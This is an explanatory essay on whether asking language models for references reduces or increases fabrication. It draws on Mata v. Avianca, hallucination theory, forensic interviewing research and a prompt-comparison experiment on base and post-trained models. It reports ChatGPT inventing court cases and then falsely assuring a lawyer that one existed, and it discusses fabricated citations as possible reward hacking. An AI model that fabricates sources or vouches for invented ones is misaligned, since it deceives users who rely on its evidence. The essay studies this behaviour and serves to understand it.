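# Does demanding evidence from a language model reduce fabrication or produce more of it?

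## What it means to demand evidence from a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that write text by predicting it. These models answer most questions fluently but get some wrong, so people who rely on them often ask for proof, such as a reference, a quotation, a reason or further detail. Software that calls a model automatically often includes the same request in its standing instructions.

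In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the federal judge Castel reconstructed one such request from a lawyer's chat history. The lawyer wanted to show that an airline's bankruptcy stops the clock on the time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. He first told ChatGPT to argue the point, and it gave a general answer in his favor that cited no cases. He then typed "provide case law", and later "show me more cases". ChatGPT returned decisions including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, supposedly issued by a federal appeals court in 2019. That decision doesn't exist, and its docket number and page reference belong to two other cases, though two of the three judges named on the panel do sit on that court. Castel wrote that, when asked for cases, "the chatbot complied by making them up." The requests added at least six invented decisions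 to a doubtful legal claim that ChatGPT had first made without sources, and the lawyer's firm filed them.

### How an invented reference comes about

A model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next piece, given the text so far, and the software picks a likely one. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it until its predictions improve. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, notes that this kind of training always requires the model to guess the next word, with no option of leaving a blank.

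A language model generates the surname, year, title and journal in a reference by the same process as the rest of its text. If the reference appeared hundreds of times in the training text, the model assigns most of the probability to the right words. If it appeared once or never, the probability is spread over many titles that would suit the field, and the model still produces one of them. The model learned the format from a vast number of genuine references, so the format is equally good in both cases and doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

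Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave answers that were wrong but plausible for a researcher like Kalai. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, dated 2002 at Carnegie Mellon. DeepSeek gave one about algebraic methods, dated 2005 at Harvard, and Llama gave one about learning and playing games, dated 2007 at MIT. The actual dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, Carnegie Mellon, 2001.

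Developers then train the base model further, to follow instructions and to please the people who rate its answers. This gives a post-trained model, the kind that chatbot users meet. Post-training can teach a model to decline. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by current standards, Anthropic found internal machinery that is on by default and leads to a statement that the model lacks the information. A signal for familiar names switches it off. The model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines those about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name; when the researchers turned the familiarity signal on by hand, it wrote that Batkin plays chess. The signal also misfires on its own, when a name is familiar and nothing else about the person is. A request for a paper by a moderately well-known researcher looks like exactly that situation. (This is one model, and by the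 company's own account its method captures only a fraction of the computation.)

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain the persistence of such guesses in two steps. The first concerns base models and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which even a skilled predictor can't infer. They prove that if a base model's probabilities fit its training text well, its error rate on such facts must be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model will get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. Who wrote which minor article in which year is surely much the same kind of fact.

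Post-training ought to remove these errors by teaching models to abstain, which means saying that they don't know or have no source, but the usual scoring discourages this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, and abstention scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever it has some chance of being right. A model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstention and the tenth gave partial credit.

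Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

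The first step is a theorem. The second is an argument about incentives, unsupported by any training run showing that different scoring makes a model abstain more. It also applies better to exam-style questions than to references, where raters' rewards may add another pressure to fabricate. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that a fake citation looks as well supported as a real one to a rater who does not look anything up. His controlled experiment on citation requests does not settle whether such rewards cause models to fabricate citations or whether models are simply following instructions.

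### What a demand can do

The field usually calls all this "hallucination", but the narrower term "fabrication" is more useful here. It means content, true or false, that a model presents as fact or evidence although nothing it has read or been given supports it. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, illustrate the distinction with the claim that people use 10% of their brains. The claim is false, but a model that repeats it has read it somewhere, so it is not a fabrication. A guessed birthday is a fabrication even if it happens to be right.

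Outsiders can rarely search a model's training text, so Agrawal and colleagues instead searched the web for each exact title and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked a sample of 100 by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. The search tests reference grounding, which means that the source exists as described. Someone has to read the source to test content grounding, which means that it contains what the model attributes to it. The fake *Varghese* opinion quotes a passage from *El Al v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court decision that doesn't contain the passage, so a search for the name *El Al v. Tseng* would not have revealed the error.

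An evidence demand is any instruction or question that asks a model to support a claim with a reference, quotation, reason or further detail. It can prevent fabrication if the model leaves out what it cannot support. It can also expose fabrication that has already happened. For example, Agrawal and colleagues asked a model in several fresh conversations who wrote a paper whose title it had produced, and got a different list of names each time. Finally, a demand can cause fabrication, as it did for the lawyer in New York.

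Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put topical questions to ten commercial models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, with and without a request for references. Without the request, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Every invented citation he counted therefore followed a request, and he concludes that prompts induce the behaviour and that it is not intrinsic to the models. This goes a little too far, because an answer without references can still contain invented facts, which he did not check. The absence of citations also depends on the questions. Naboulsi used questions that themselves call for a publication or a court decision, and 67.7% of answers cited something without any further instruction. The safer reading is that a demand for references leads the model to supply them, whether real or invented.

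### How demands differ

One way demands for evidence differ is in their timing. A demand made with the question can affect what the model claims, while a demand made after the answer is only a request to support a claim the model has already made.

It also matters whether the model can see its earlier answer. In the same conversation, that answer is part of the text the model is continuing. In a separate session without the earlier answer, the model has to make up any invented detail again, and the two versions may not match. When the New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

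The model's access to sources also matters. When it answers from memory, without search or supplied documents, any source it names must come from training. If it is given documents, it can copy from the relevant text, which helps but does not eliminate fabrication. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that invented references persist when models can search the web, and in *GhostCite* (2026), a test of 13 models, online search had no consistent effect on the rate. Something like this follows from the scoring argument, because a guess still scores better than a blank answer when a search finds nothing.

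Not every demand for evidence lets a model abstain. To collect titles for their study, Agrawal and colleagues told models to list five existing references on a topic and to output only the titles, which left a model no way to indicate that it could recall only three. A model may still fabricate when the prompt allows it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

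Finally, someone may check the model's evidence against a document, database or search result that the model did not write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. The participants rarely asked for sources until the researchers showed them example prompts. They then went through the same questions again, using follow-up prompts that asked for sources, explanations and second thoughts. In 44 of 47 cases they submitted the same answer as before, while their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The sample is tiny, but the extra support apparently made people more confident without making them more accurate. Checking the sources seemed to help, as people did so in 7 of the 11 cases where they reached a right answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one. But a check helps only if the person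 acts on the result. The New York lawyer looked up *Varghese* and could not find it, but still submitted it to the court because he supposed that ChatGPT had access to something he did not.

### Counting fabrications

Studies report fabrication either per citation, as the share of cited items that the model invented, or per answer, as the share of answers with at least one invented item. A demand for evidence can greatly change the rate per answer without changing the rate per citation. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and invents 40% of its references whatever the instructions. If only 10 of its answers include a reference, and each of those includes just one, 4 answers contain an invented reference. If a demand for evidence leads the model to include one reference in every answer, 40 answers do.

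| | No demand | Demand for references |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that cite anything | 40 | 90 |
| References per citing answer | 1 | 2 |
| Real references | 24 | 108 |
| Invented references | 16 | 72 |
| Rate per citation | 40% | 40% |
| Answers with a fabrication | 16 | about 58 |

The last figure assumes that errors are independent. The chance that both references in an answer are real is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so 64% of the 90 answers contain at least one fake. In practice errors probably cluster, since an obscure topic will affect both references. With perfect clustering the figure would be 36, which is still more than double the original 16. So the model is no worse at citing than before, but a random answer is far more likely to contain a fake. A user who checks every reference is better off, with 108 real ones instead of 24.

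Real data show the same gap between the share of citations that are invented and the number of invented citations. In Naser's audit, the shares were fairly close, at 23.3% for GPT-5-nano and 28.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But DeepSeek-V3.1 cited far more on identical prompts, and it produced 2,448 invented citations to GPT-5-nano's 767. Asking for citations can also increase the number per answer without increasing the share of answers that cite something. In Naboulsi's experiment, the request raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48, while the share of answers with citations stayed about the same (67.7% without the request and 66.6% with it).

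Rates from different studies are hard to compare even when both are measured per citation. Fabrication rates range from 11.4% to 56.8% across Naser's models and from 14.23% to 94.93% across those in *GhostCite*. The ranges differ partly because the studies chose different models and topics, and partly because they have different rules for what counts as invented. Naser scores each citation out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and accepts any score of 80 or more. A citation with a real title, the right year and entirely wrong authors therefore scores 80 and passes. Naboulsi counts a real title with another paper's authors as a fabrication, reasoning that no such work exists.

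Abstention also complicates the fabrication rate per answer. Naboulsi codes an answer with no citations as free of fabrication, which is reasonable when the model reports having no source. But a model that never cites anything would get a perfect score, so a low rate per answer means little without a count of the real references provided.

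## What forensic interviewing research found about questions and fabrication

Police interviewers have much the same problem with people. When they press a witness or suspect for more detail, they may get a true memory, a lie, or something the person made up on the spot because the question seemed to need an answer. Psychologists can tell these apart in the laboratory because they choose the film or stage the event that the person describes. Such experiments have helped memory researchers find out which questions lead honest witnesses to invent things, and deception researchers find out which questions reveal that someone is lying.

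### Liars and confabulating witnesses

A confabulating witness fills a gap in memory without meaning to deceive anyone, whereas a liar knows what happened and wants to hide it from the interviewer. Gudjonsson (2021), in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, describes people who fill such gaps with "imaginary experiences that they believe to be true". Spontaneous confabulation is rare and may have a physical cause. More often, something provokes confabulation in a person whose memory of the event is weak, and it usually passes.

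Liars have a secret to protect, so they behave in ways that an interviewer can exploit. According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), liars often avoid mentioning anything incriminating and keep their stories simple so that there is less to contradict later. In one experiment from the review, everyone carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about the reason for it. The interviewer never asked about the reason, so the liars could have answered every question truthfully and in full, but they still gave fewer details than the truth-tellers.

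Confabulating witnesses sincerely believe their invented answers, so they have nothing to hide and no reason to be brief or vague. An interviewing technique that works because liars hold back information may not work on them.

People can also knowingly make something up and later come to believe it. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023), in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, review experiments in which people who made something up, or falsely denied something, later misremembered what had happened. The best-known experiments on invented testimony depend on such a change. Their participants know at first that they are guessing, but some later mistake their guesses for memories.

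### Forcing a witness to answer

The standard experiment dates from 1998, when the psychologists Ackil and Zaragoza showed children and college students a nine-minute clip from *Looking for Miracles*, a film set in a summer camp. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. After the clip, an interviewer questioned each participant, and some of the questions were about things that had clearly not happened. Participants in the forced group had to answer every question and guess when unsure. Those in the control group got the same questions but were told to answer only when certain. In a memory test a week later, participants said whether they remembered talking about a given detail in the interview and whether they remembered seeing it in the film.

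Some participants said they had seen things they had made up, and the children did this more than the college students. In later experiments, adults accepted their own inventions as true in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, according to *The Impact of Emotion and Sex on Fabrication and False Memory Formation* (Johannsdottir, Rafnsdottir and colleagues, 2021).

The usual explanation is that people have no direct record of where a memory came from and must infer it from what the memory is like. Memories of things they saw tend to include sights, sounds and a setting, while memories of things they thought up tend to include traces of reasoning. In one later experiment, researchers showed people a video of a carjacking and asked what logo was on the suspect's shirt, which had none. To answer, a witness has to picture a shirt with a logo. A week later, the witness may still remember the picture but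 forget that it began as a guess.

An interviewer can make this worse by approving of the answer. In experiments that Riesthuis and colleagues review, the interviewer told some participants that their invented answer was correct and gave others a neutral "O.K." A week later, those who had heard the confirmation had more false memories and more confidence in them. They also repeated the same invention more often and came up with it faster. Some of these effects were still there one to two months later. In two experiments published in *Applied Cognitive Psychology*, Rich and colleagues found that people who had received confirmation also volunteered more invented events when they told the whole story in their own words, even when the researchers had warned them beforehand that the interview had been misleading.

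Invented events take longer to become false memories than invented details do. In one experiment, the clip showed a camp counsellor losing her balance, falling and knocking food off a table. The interviewer falsely told participants that a prank had caused the fall and made them describe the prank, who played it and how. Participants who had been warned about misleading questions showed no reliable sign of believing in the prank after one week, but they did after eight weeks, including people who had rejected it earlier. Follow-up work by the same researchers suggests that people are especially likely to come to believe an invention when it explains something that really happened, as the prank explained the fall.

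### How much of this comes from force?

Riesthuis and colleagues pooled 25 results from 12 studies, with 1,387 participants, and found that forcing people to answer increased false memories, with an average effect size of 0.61. This effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. At 0.61, a random member of the forced group has a 67% chance of reporting more invented details than a random member of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no difference. Results varied so widely that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.84 to 2.05, and a negative value would mean that forcing people to answer reduced false memories. The researchers left out the 1998 experiment because they could not get the necessary data. When Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2014) ran their own version, forced answers produced false memories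 only in the youngest children.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. The average effect is 1.12 in studies that compare details a person had to invent with false details the same person first encounters in the final test. It is 0.32, with a margin of error that includes zero, in studies that compare people who had to answer with people who did not. The difference is probably due to the questions themselves. A witness who hears "What logo was on the suspect's shirt?" wrongly learns that there was a logo. In two studies that allowed both comparisons, even people under no pressure gave more answers to false questions they had heard before than to new ones.

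The experiments show less about pressure than the name "forced confabulation" suggests. Part of the harm comes from asking about something that doesn't exist, which an interviewer can do without applying pressure. Riesthuis and colleagues therefore advise police to avoid pressure, closed questions and suggestive questions, and to ask open questions, which get longer and more accurate reports.

Permission to say "I don't know" keeps many people from inventing answers. In the carjacking experiments, one group had to answer every question, while another could say they didn't know. Many people in the second group never made up an answer to the impossible questions, but those who did were more likely to repeat it later than people who had been forced to guess (pooled effect −0.36, forced compared with voluntary).

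Riesthuis and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because the analysis dropped everyone who had sensibly declined to answer. They also suspect that the people who did answer believed what they said. If they are right, the option to decline would reduce the number of inventions, mainly by removing answers that people know are guesses, but would leave the inventions that are hardest to correct.

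People can invent many answers when an interviewer encourages them to respond but doesn't force them. Johannsdottir and colleagues showed 120 students either a neutral scene from a television series or one in which a gang member accidentally kills a woman. The interviewer then asked twelve questions, four of them about things that had not happened, and encouraged students to answer even when they did not know. They invented answers to 42% of the false questions about the neutral scene and 67% of those about the killing. Of the 60 students who saw the neutral scene, 49 answered at least one false question. The experiment had no group without encouragement, so it can't show how many invented answers the encouragement added.

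### Questions that expose a liar

Without special questions, people are poor at spotting lies. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, cite an analysis of 206 studies in which more than 20,000 judges told truth from lies 54% of the time. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have tried to design interviews that make liars and truth-tellers answer differently. Vrij and colleagues report these pooled results:

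| Technique | What the researchers measured | Studies | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic use of evidence | How well the statement fits the interviewer's evidence | 8 | 1.06 |
| Verifiability approach | Number of details an investigator could check | 14 | 0.42 |
| Verifiability approach, with a request for such details | Number of details an investigator could check | Some of the same 14 | 0.80 |
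| Cognitive approach, including unexpected questions | Gain over a standard interview in telling liars from truth-tellers | 25 | 0.42 |

The figure for the cognitive approach measures improvement over ordinary questioning, so it is not directly comparable with the others, which measure differences between truth-tellers and liars.

#### Withholding the evidence

Suppose the police have camera footage of a suspect collecting a package from a deposit box at the central station. An interviewer who opens with the footage gives a guilty suspect the chance to make up an innocent reason for the visit. In a technique called the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer first asks the suspect to describe the day in their own words, without mentioning the station. A guilty suspect tends to leave the visit out or deny it, while an innocent one has no reason to.

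The interviewer then reveals the evidence in steps, first telling the suspect that the police have information about a recent visit to the station, and only later that a camera recorded the package, the floor, the date and the time. A guilty suspect who adjusts their story at each step ends up contradicting the evidence, their earlier account, or both.

With an effect size of 1.06, a random truth-teller's statement will fit the evidence better than a random liar's about 77% of the time. This is still a modest basis for judging an individual. If half of all suspects lie and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an interviewer using only this cue and the best possible cut-off would be right about 70% of the time.

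The true figure may be lower. Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021), in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, updated the earlier pooled analysis. They confirmed that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often when the interviewer reveals it late or gradually than at the start. They also found signs of small-study effects, meaning that effects tended to be larger in the smaller studies. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, and Oleszkiewicz and Watson urge considerable caution about the size of some effects.

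More recently, Luke and Granhag (2023), in *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach*, proposed using the contradictions during the interview. The interviewer challenges a mismatch between the statement and the evidence in order to persuade the suspect to reveal more information. The original technique was a way to detect lies.

#### Asking for details that can be checked

Strategic use of evidence works only if the interviewer already has some evidence, whereas the verifiability approach asks the interviewee to provide it. Detailed stories are more convincing, but every detail gives an investigator a possible lead, so a good compromise for a liar is to give many details that nobody can check. Researchers therefore count the details that an investigator could check, such as activities with a named companion, purchases that leave a receipt, phone calls, or anything done in view of a security camera.

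Truth-tellers provide more checkable details than liars do. The gap roughly doubles, from 0.42 to 0.80, when the interviewer asks people to include such details wherever possible, because truth-tellers respond more to the request. Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022), in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, note that explaining the technique to interviewees also widens the gap, so liars don't seem able to defeat it just by knowing how it works. Many other cues lack this advantage. For example, a liar who knew that investigators judged people by the total amount of detail could provide more of it.

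The score counts details that an investigator could check. In an example from Vrij, Fisher and Leal, a man who describes a shopping trip with "my friend Fred" gets credit for mentioning Fred even if no one ever calls Fred. The count is informative only because liars expect that someone might check. It would not be informative about a person who didn't expect a check or who sincerely believed a false account.

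#### Unexpected questions

Liars who expect an interview prepare for it, but they have to guess what the interviewer will ask. An unexpected question forces them to invent an answer on the spot, whereas a truth-teller can try to remember one. In theory, liars' answers should become shorter, vaguer or less consistent, while truth-tellers' answers stay much the same. Asking unexpected questions is one part of the cognitive approach to lie detection, which also includes making the interview more demanding, for example by asking for the story in reverse order.

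An earlier pooled analysis found 71% correct classification with the cognitive approach, against 56% for standard interviews. Levine and colleagues objected that the 71% combined results from statistical programs and human judges. The programs, which classified the interviews from coded transcripts, were right 78% of the time, while the human judges were right 62% of the time.

Parkhouse and Ormerod then tested the technique on interviewers who had to decide immediately whether someone was lying. Sixty students crossed a university campus to collect boxes from a distant room, and sixty others received the same instructions and a map but only pretended to have gone. Ten trained interviewers, who did not know who was lying, conducted twelve interviews each. Every interview began with five ordinary questions about the task. The next five were either more ordinary questions, questions about how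 the interviewee had planned the trip, or questions about space and time, such as where the boxes had been in relation to the door.

| Last five questions | Truth-tellers judged correctly | Liars judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| About planning | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| About space and time | 75% | 55% | 65% |

Overall accuracy was 54%, not reliably better than chance. The interviewers tended to believe people, so with ordinary questions they missed four out of five liars. Accuracy with questions about space and time was 65%, which narrowly fell short of statistical significance. With only 40 interviews of each type, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it is better evidence against a large benefit than against a smaller one.

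The results are more damaging to the theory behind the technique, which predicted that unexpected questions would be harder only for liars. Truth-tellers found them harder too, by about as much. In a second experiment, people who had not done the interviews read the transcripts and judged more accurately when the questions had been unexpected, especially when they concerned space and time. The answers apparently contained useful differences that the interviewers missed during the interviews. Knowing which verbal cues matter may also help. In a pooled analysis that Vrij and colleagues cite, observers of cognitive-approach interviews were right 76% of the time if they knew the cues and 52% if they did not.

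Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019), in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, found no difference in detail or plausibility between liars' and truth-tellers' answers across 77 usable interviews. Their participants planned to install either a virus or a harmless presentation program on a university computer, and those with the virus used the presentation program as a cover story. Someone posing as a service-desk employee stopped them and asked five questions about their intentions, then five less predictable ones about their planning. The lack of difference held for both kinds of question, though both groups gave longer answers to the less predictable ones.

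In the earlier studies of intentions that Bogaard and colleagues tabulate, liars sometimes gave fewer details than truth-tellers, sometimes more and sometimes the same number. Lies about plans may be harder to detect than lies about the past, because neither the liar nor the truth-teller has experienced the event yet.

#### Interviewing pairs apart

Simply comparing the answers of two suspects who share an alibi, after questioning them separately, is a poor way to detect lies, as Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016) explain in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a review of 20 studies. Lying partners agree on a story and repeat it, while truthful partners rarely prepare and each reconstruct the event from memory, losing, adding and changing details. As a result, lying pairs are often as consistent as truthful ones and sometimes more so. In one study, observers who judged pairs of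 adults were right between 52.5% and 70% of the time.

Comparing answers works better when the interviewer asks about something the liars did not think to discuss. In one experiment, pairs had lunch in a restaurant or pretended that they had, and the interviewer questioned each person alone. Lying and truthful pairs agreed equally well about what they had done in general, but lying pairs agreed less about details such as where they had sat relative to the front door or how long the food had taken to arrive. The researchers could classify 60% to 80% of participants correctly from such answers. Later studies with adults and children mostly support the finding.

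Someone who compares two partners' answers can check the transcripts for incompatible descriptions of the same table, whereas the interviewers in the campus experiment had to judge whether a single answer sounded true. The interviewer still has to choose the question well. Vernham and colleagues note that truthful groups are especially consistent about the salient parts of an event, so a question about something nobody would notice could make honest partners look like liars.

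#### How far to trust the evidence

People who helped develop these techniques also produced much of the evidence for them. In their review, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues say that Granhag's and Hartwig's laboratories dominate research on the strategic use of evidence, Nahari's and Vrij's dominate research on the verifiability approach, and Vrij's dominates research on the cognitive approach. They call this concentration a limitation and say that successful tests in independent laboratories would give people more confidence.

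The ranking of the techniques is also less certain than the effect sizes suggest. The strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer has evidence, has the largest effect, but Vrij and colleagues note that this may reflect how the experiments are designed. Researchers design experiments on that technique so that liars have something to contradict. Experiments on the cognitive approach often just ask people about a trip or a memorable event, which may give truth-tellers little unusual detail to report.

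Laboratory interviews also differ from real ones. Vrij, Fisher and Leal point out that the techniques need long, uninterrupted answers. Real interviewers typically ask many questions and get short replies, and border officials may not have time for longer ones.

### Predictions for language models

A language model that invents a reference looks more like a confabulating witness than a liar. The chatbots that got Kalai's dissertation wrong showed no sign of concealing the right title. The comparison is loose, because answering changes a witness's memory but does not ordinarily change the model. Still, the research suggests five predictions, though there is a reason to doubt each.

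- Forced answers create invention. A prompt that requires five references should produce more fabrication than one that asks for any the model can support. So should a prompt that wrongly assumes references exist, just as a question about a nonexistent logo misleads a witness without any pressure. The prediction could fail because models may need no push. If training already favors guessing over abstention, an instruction to answer may add very little.

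- Permission to say "I don't know" reduces invention. It works for people because they can often tell a guess from a memory, at least on the same day. A model may have only a rough equivalent, like the unreliable familiarity signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and DeepSeek-V3 guessed Kalai's birthday despite having permission not to answer. Permission could also lead a model to leave out real references along with the fakes.

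- Separate open questions expose invention. A model's invented details should differ between sessions, like lying partners' accounts of the restaurant. Agrawal and colleagues modelled their questions about authors on interviews of this kind. But two sessions with one model are much less independent than two suspects. If training has made one wrong answer far more probable than the rest, both sessions will probably give it. A poorly learned true answer might vary between sessions and look like an invention.

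- Withheld evidence exposes contradictions. Someone who has a document should therefore ask what it says before showing it to the model. With suspects, this works because guilty people steer around what the interviewer might know. A model without the document has nothing to steer around, so a contradiction would show only that its answer was wrong. For a user who wants to catch errors, that may be enough. Revealing the evidence in steps is less promising, because the model may simply adapt its answer to each new piece.

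- Requests for checkable detail help only if someone checks. Human liars hold such details back because they fear a check, so the request is useful even when none follows. The exact details that ChatGPT supplied for *Varghese* only made the case look more real until someone looked them up. The prediction may be too pessimistic, however. A request for something as exact as a docket number might lead a well-trained model to abstain where a vaguer request would not.

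## Asking a model for references from memory

To show that a demand for references causes fabrication, a researcher has to put the same questions to the same models with and without the demand. Most studies include only the demand and count the invented references. That count shows how reliable the references are, but not what the models would have written without the demand. Naboulsi tested both conditions, changing only the prompt, and registered his predictions before he queried any model.

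### An experiment that changes only the prompt

The experiment has 900 questions, each of which calls for a publication or a court decision. A third concern US federal case law, a third concern research in fields such as psychology, statistics and machine learning, and a third concern medicine. Each field has 100 questions in each of these groups:

- Well known: the work exists and many others cite it. Half of the research papers in this group have at least 10,000 citations.
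- Obscure but real: the work exists but has only 2 to 49 citations, so a model is unlikely to have learned its details.
- Unanswerable: the work does not exist. Naboulsi compared each made-up title with several databases and rejected any that came close to a real one.

All the real works date from before 2023, so every model's training text could have included them.

The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Developers of closed models do not release the base versions, so a comparison between base and post-trained models has to use open ones. Naboulsi chose two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and OLMo 2, with 13 billion. For each, he ran four checkpoints, which are versions saved at successive stages of training: the base model, the model after training on example answers, the model after further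 training on preferences between answers, and the final release. This gave him three base checkpoints and nine post-trained ones.

He then put every question to every checkpoint with four prompts:

| Prompt | What followed the question |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing |
| Citations expected | A request for at least two supporting academic citations, with authors, year, title and venue or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) |
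| Abstention permitted | An instruction to admit uncertainty about whether a source exists, because this is better than a wrong citation |
| Length matched | A request for a thorough, detailed answer of at least three paragraphs, with no mention of sources |

The experiment produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Software looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search judged the 31,980 that the databases had not confirmed. An answer counts as a fabrication if it has at least one invented citation. The judging model did not consider whether a source supported the claim, so the experiment measures reference grounding but not content grounding.

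Automatic checking on this scale makes mistakes. Naboulsi labelled 150 citations by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. Of the 20 that the databases had confirmed, 8 were invented, so he sent another 6,852 confirmed citations to the judging model and reports his results with and without this correction. The judging model was also wrong about 12 of the 60 sampled citations it had classified as invented. Nobody else labelled the sample, so we can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed with him. The absolute rates are therefore rough, but large differences between prompts are more reliable, especially when they appear both with and without the correction.

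### What the demand changed

The request for citations more than doubled the fabrication rate per answer in post-trained checkpoints. In base checkpoints, fabrication almost disappeared.

| Checkpoints | Neutral | Citations expected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |

These figures come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions and between checkpoints. In the raw counts, the rate rose from 39.5% to 68.9% in post-trained checkpoints and fell from 15.8% to 2.5% in base ones. Without the correction for wrongly confirmed citations, the estimated rise in post-trained checkpoints is smaller, from 31.7% to 57.2%. The increase is therefore around 25 to 40 percentage points, depending on how strictly one checks. The contrast between base and post-trained checkpoints was large in all three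 fields.

If anything, the comparison understates the effect that demanding evidence can have, because the questions already invite a source and so even the neutral prompt encourages citation. With an ordinary factual question, a model might cite nothing until someone asks.

Across all four prompts, the OLMo base model cited something in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final release, so the low rate in base checkpoints is not evidence that they cite carefully. Base models may not follow instructions, and when asked for citations, these models mostly stopped citing altogether.

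A later addition to the experiment confirmed the rise in post-trained models but not the fall in base ones. Naboulsi had planned to use 23 checkpoints and noticed only after his main analysis that he had used 12. He added three from the original list: another post-trained version of the larger Llama, and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With 15 checkpoints, asking for citations raised the post-trained models' rate from 35.2% to 74.9%, almost exactly as before. The base models' rate fell only from 11.9% to 10.1% because the new base model, for reasons Naboulsi does not know, behaved like a post-trained one. Its raw rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

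The increase also varied with the kind of question. Combining the coefficients that Naboulsi published for his twelve-checkpoint analysis gives these estimated rates per answer for the nine post-trained checkpoints:

| Question | Neutral | Length matched | Citations expected | Abstention permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 14% | 13% | 63% | 10% |
| Obscure but real | 31% | 37% | 73% | 5% |
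| Unanswerable | 66% | 87% | 83% | 15% |

The demand increased fabrication most for well-known works, where the estimated rate rose from 14% to 63%. A likely reason is that it required more than one citation. A model that has learned a famous paper can name it in reply to a plain question, but it may have to use a paper it has learned less well for the second citation. So even when a model names the right paper, its next few references may not be as good.

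About two-thirds of answers to unanswerable questions contained fabrications, even without an explicit demand for evidence. These questions assume that a nonexistent work exists, much as the question put to witnesses about the shirt logo assumed there was a logo. Adding a request for citations made less difference than the false assumption did.

### Longer answers and more citations

Models might fabricate more under the citations prompt simply because they write longer answers, which have more room for citations. The length-matched prompt, which tests this possibility, raised the fabrication rate in post-trained checkpoints from 34% to 45%, compared with 74% when Naboulsi asked for citations. The remaining gap is 28 points with the correction and 13 without it. Length accounts for part of the effect, but on average asking for citations adds a good deal more.

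The exception is unanswerable questions, for which asking for a longer answer produced at least as much fabrication as asking for citations. In the raw counts for all twelve checkpoints, the rates were 68.1% for longer answers and 60.8% for citations. Naboulsi mentions this reversal without building on it, but it means that asking for more detail can be as risky as asking for references when a question wrongly assumes that a source exists.

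The number of citations is harder to separate from the effect of the demand, since extra citations alone make an answer more likely to contain an invention. Naboulsi measured the effect in odds, the chance that an answer contains an invention divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the demand multiplied the odds 6.75 times as much in post-trained checkpoints as in base ones. When he adjusted for the number of citations, the figure fell to 2.28. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the extra citations, but the adjustment doesn't divide the effect cleanly into two parts, because the demand itself causes those citations.

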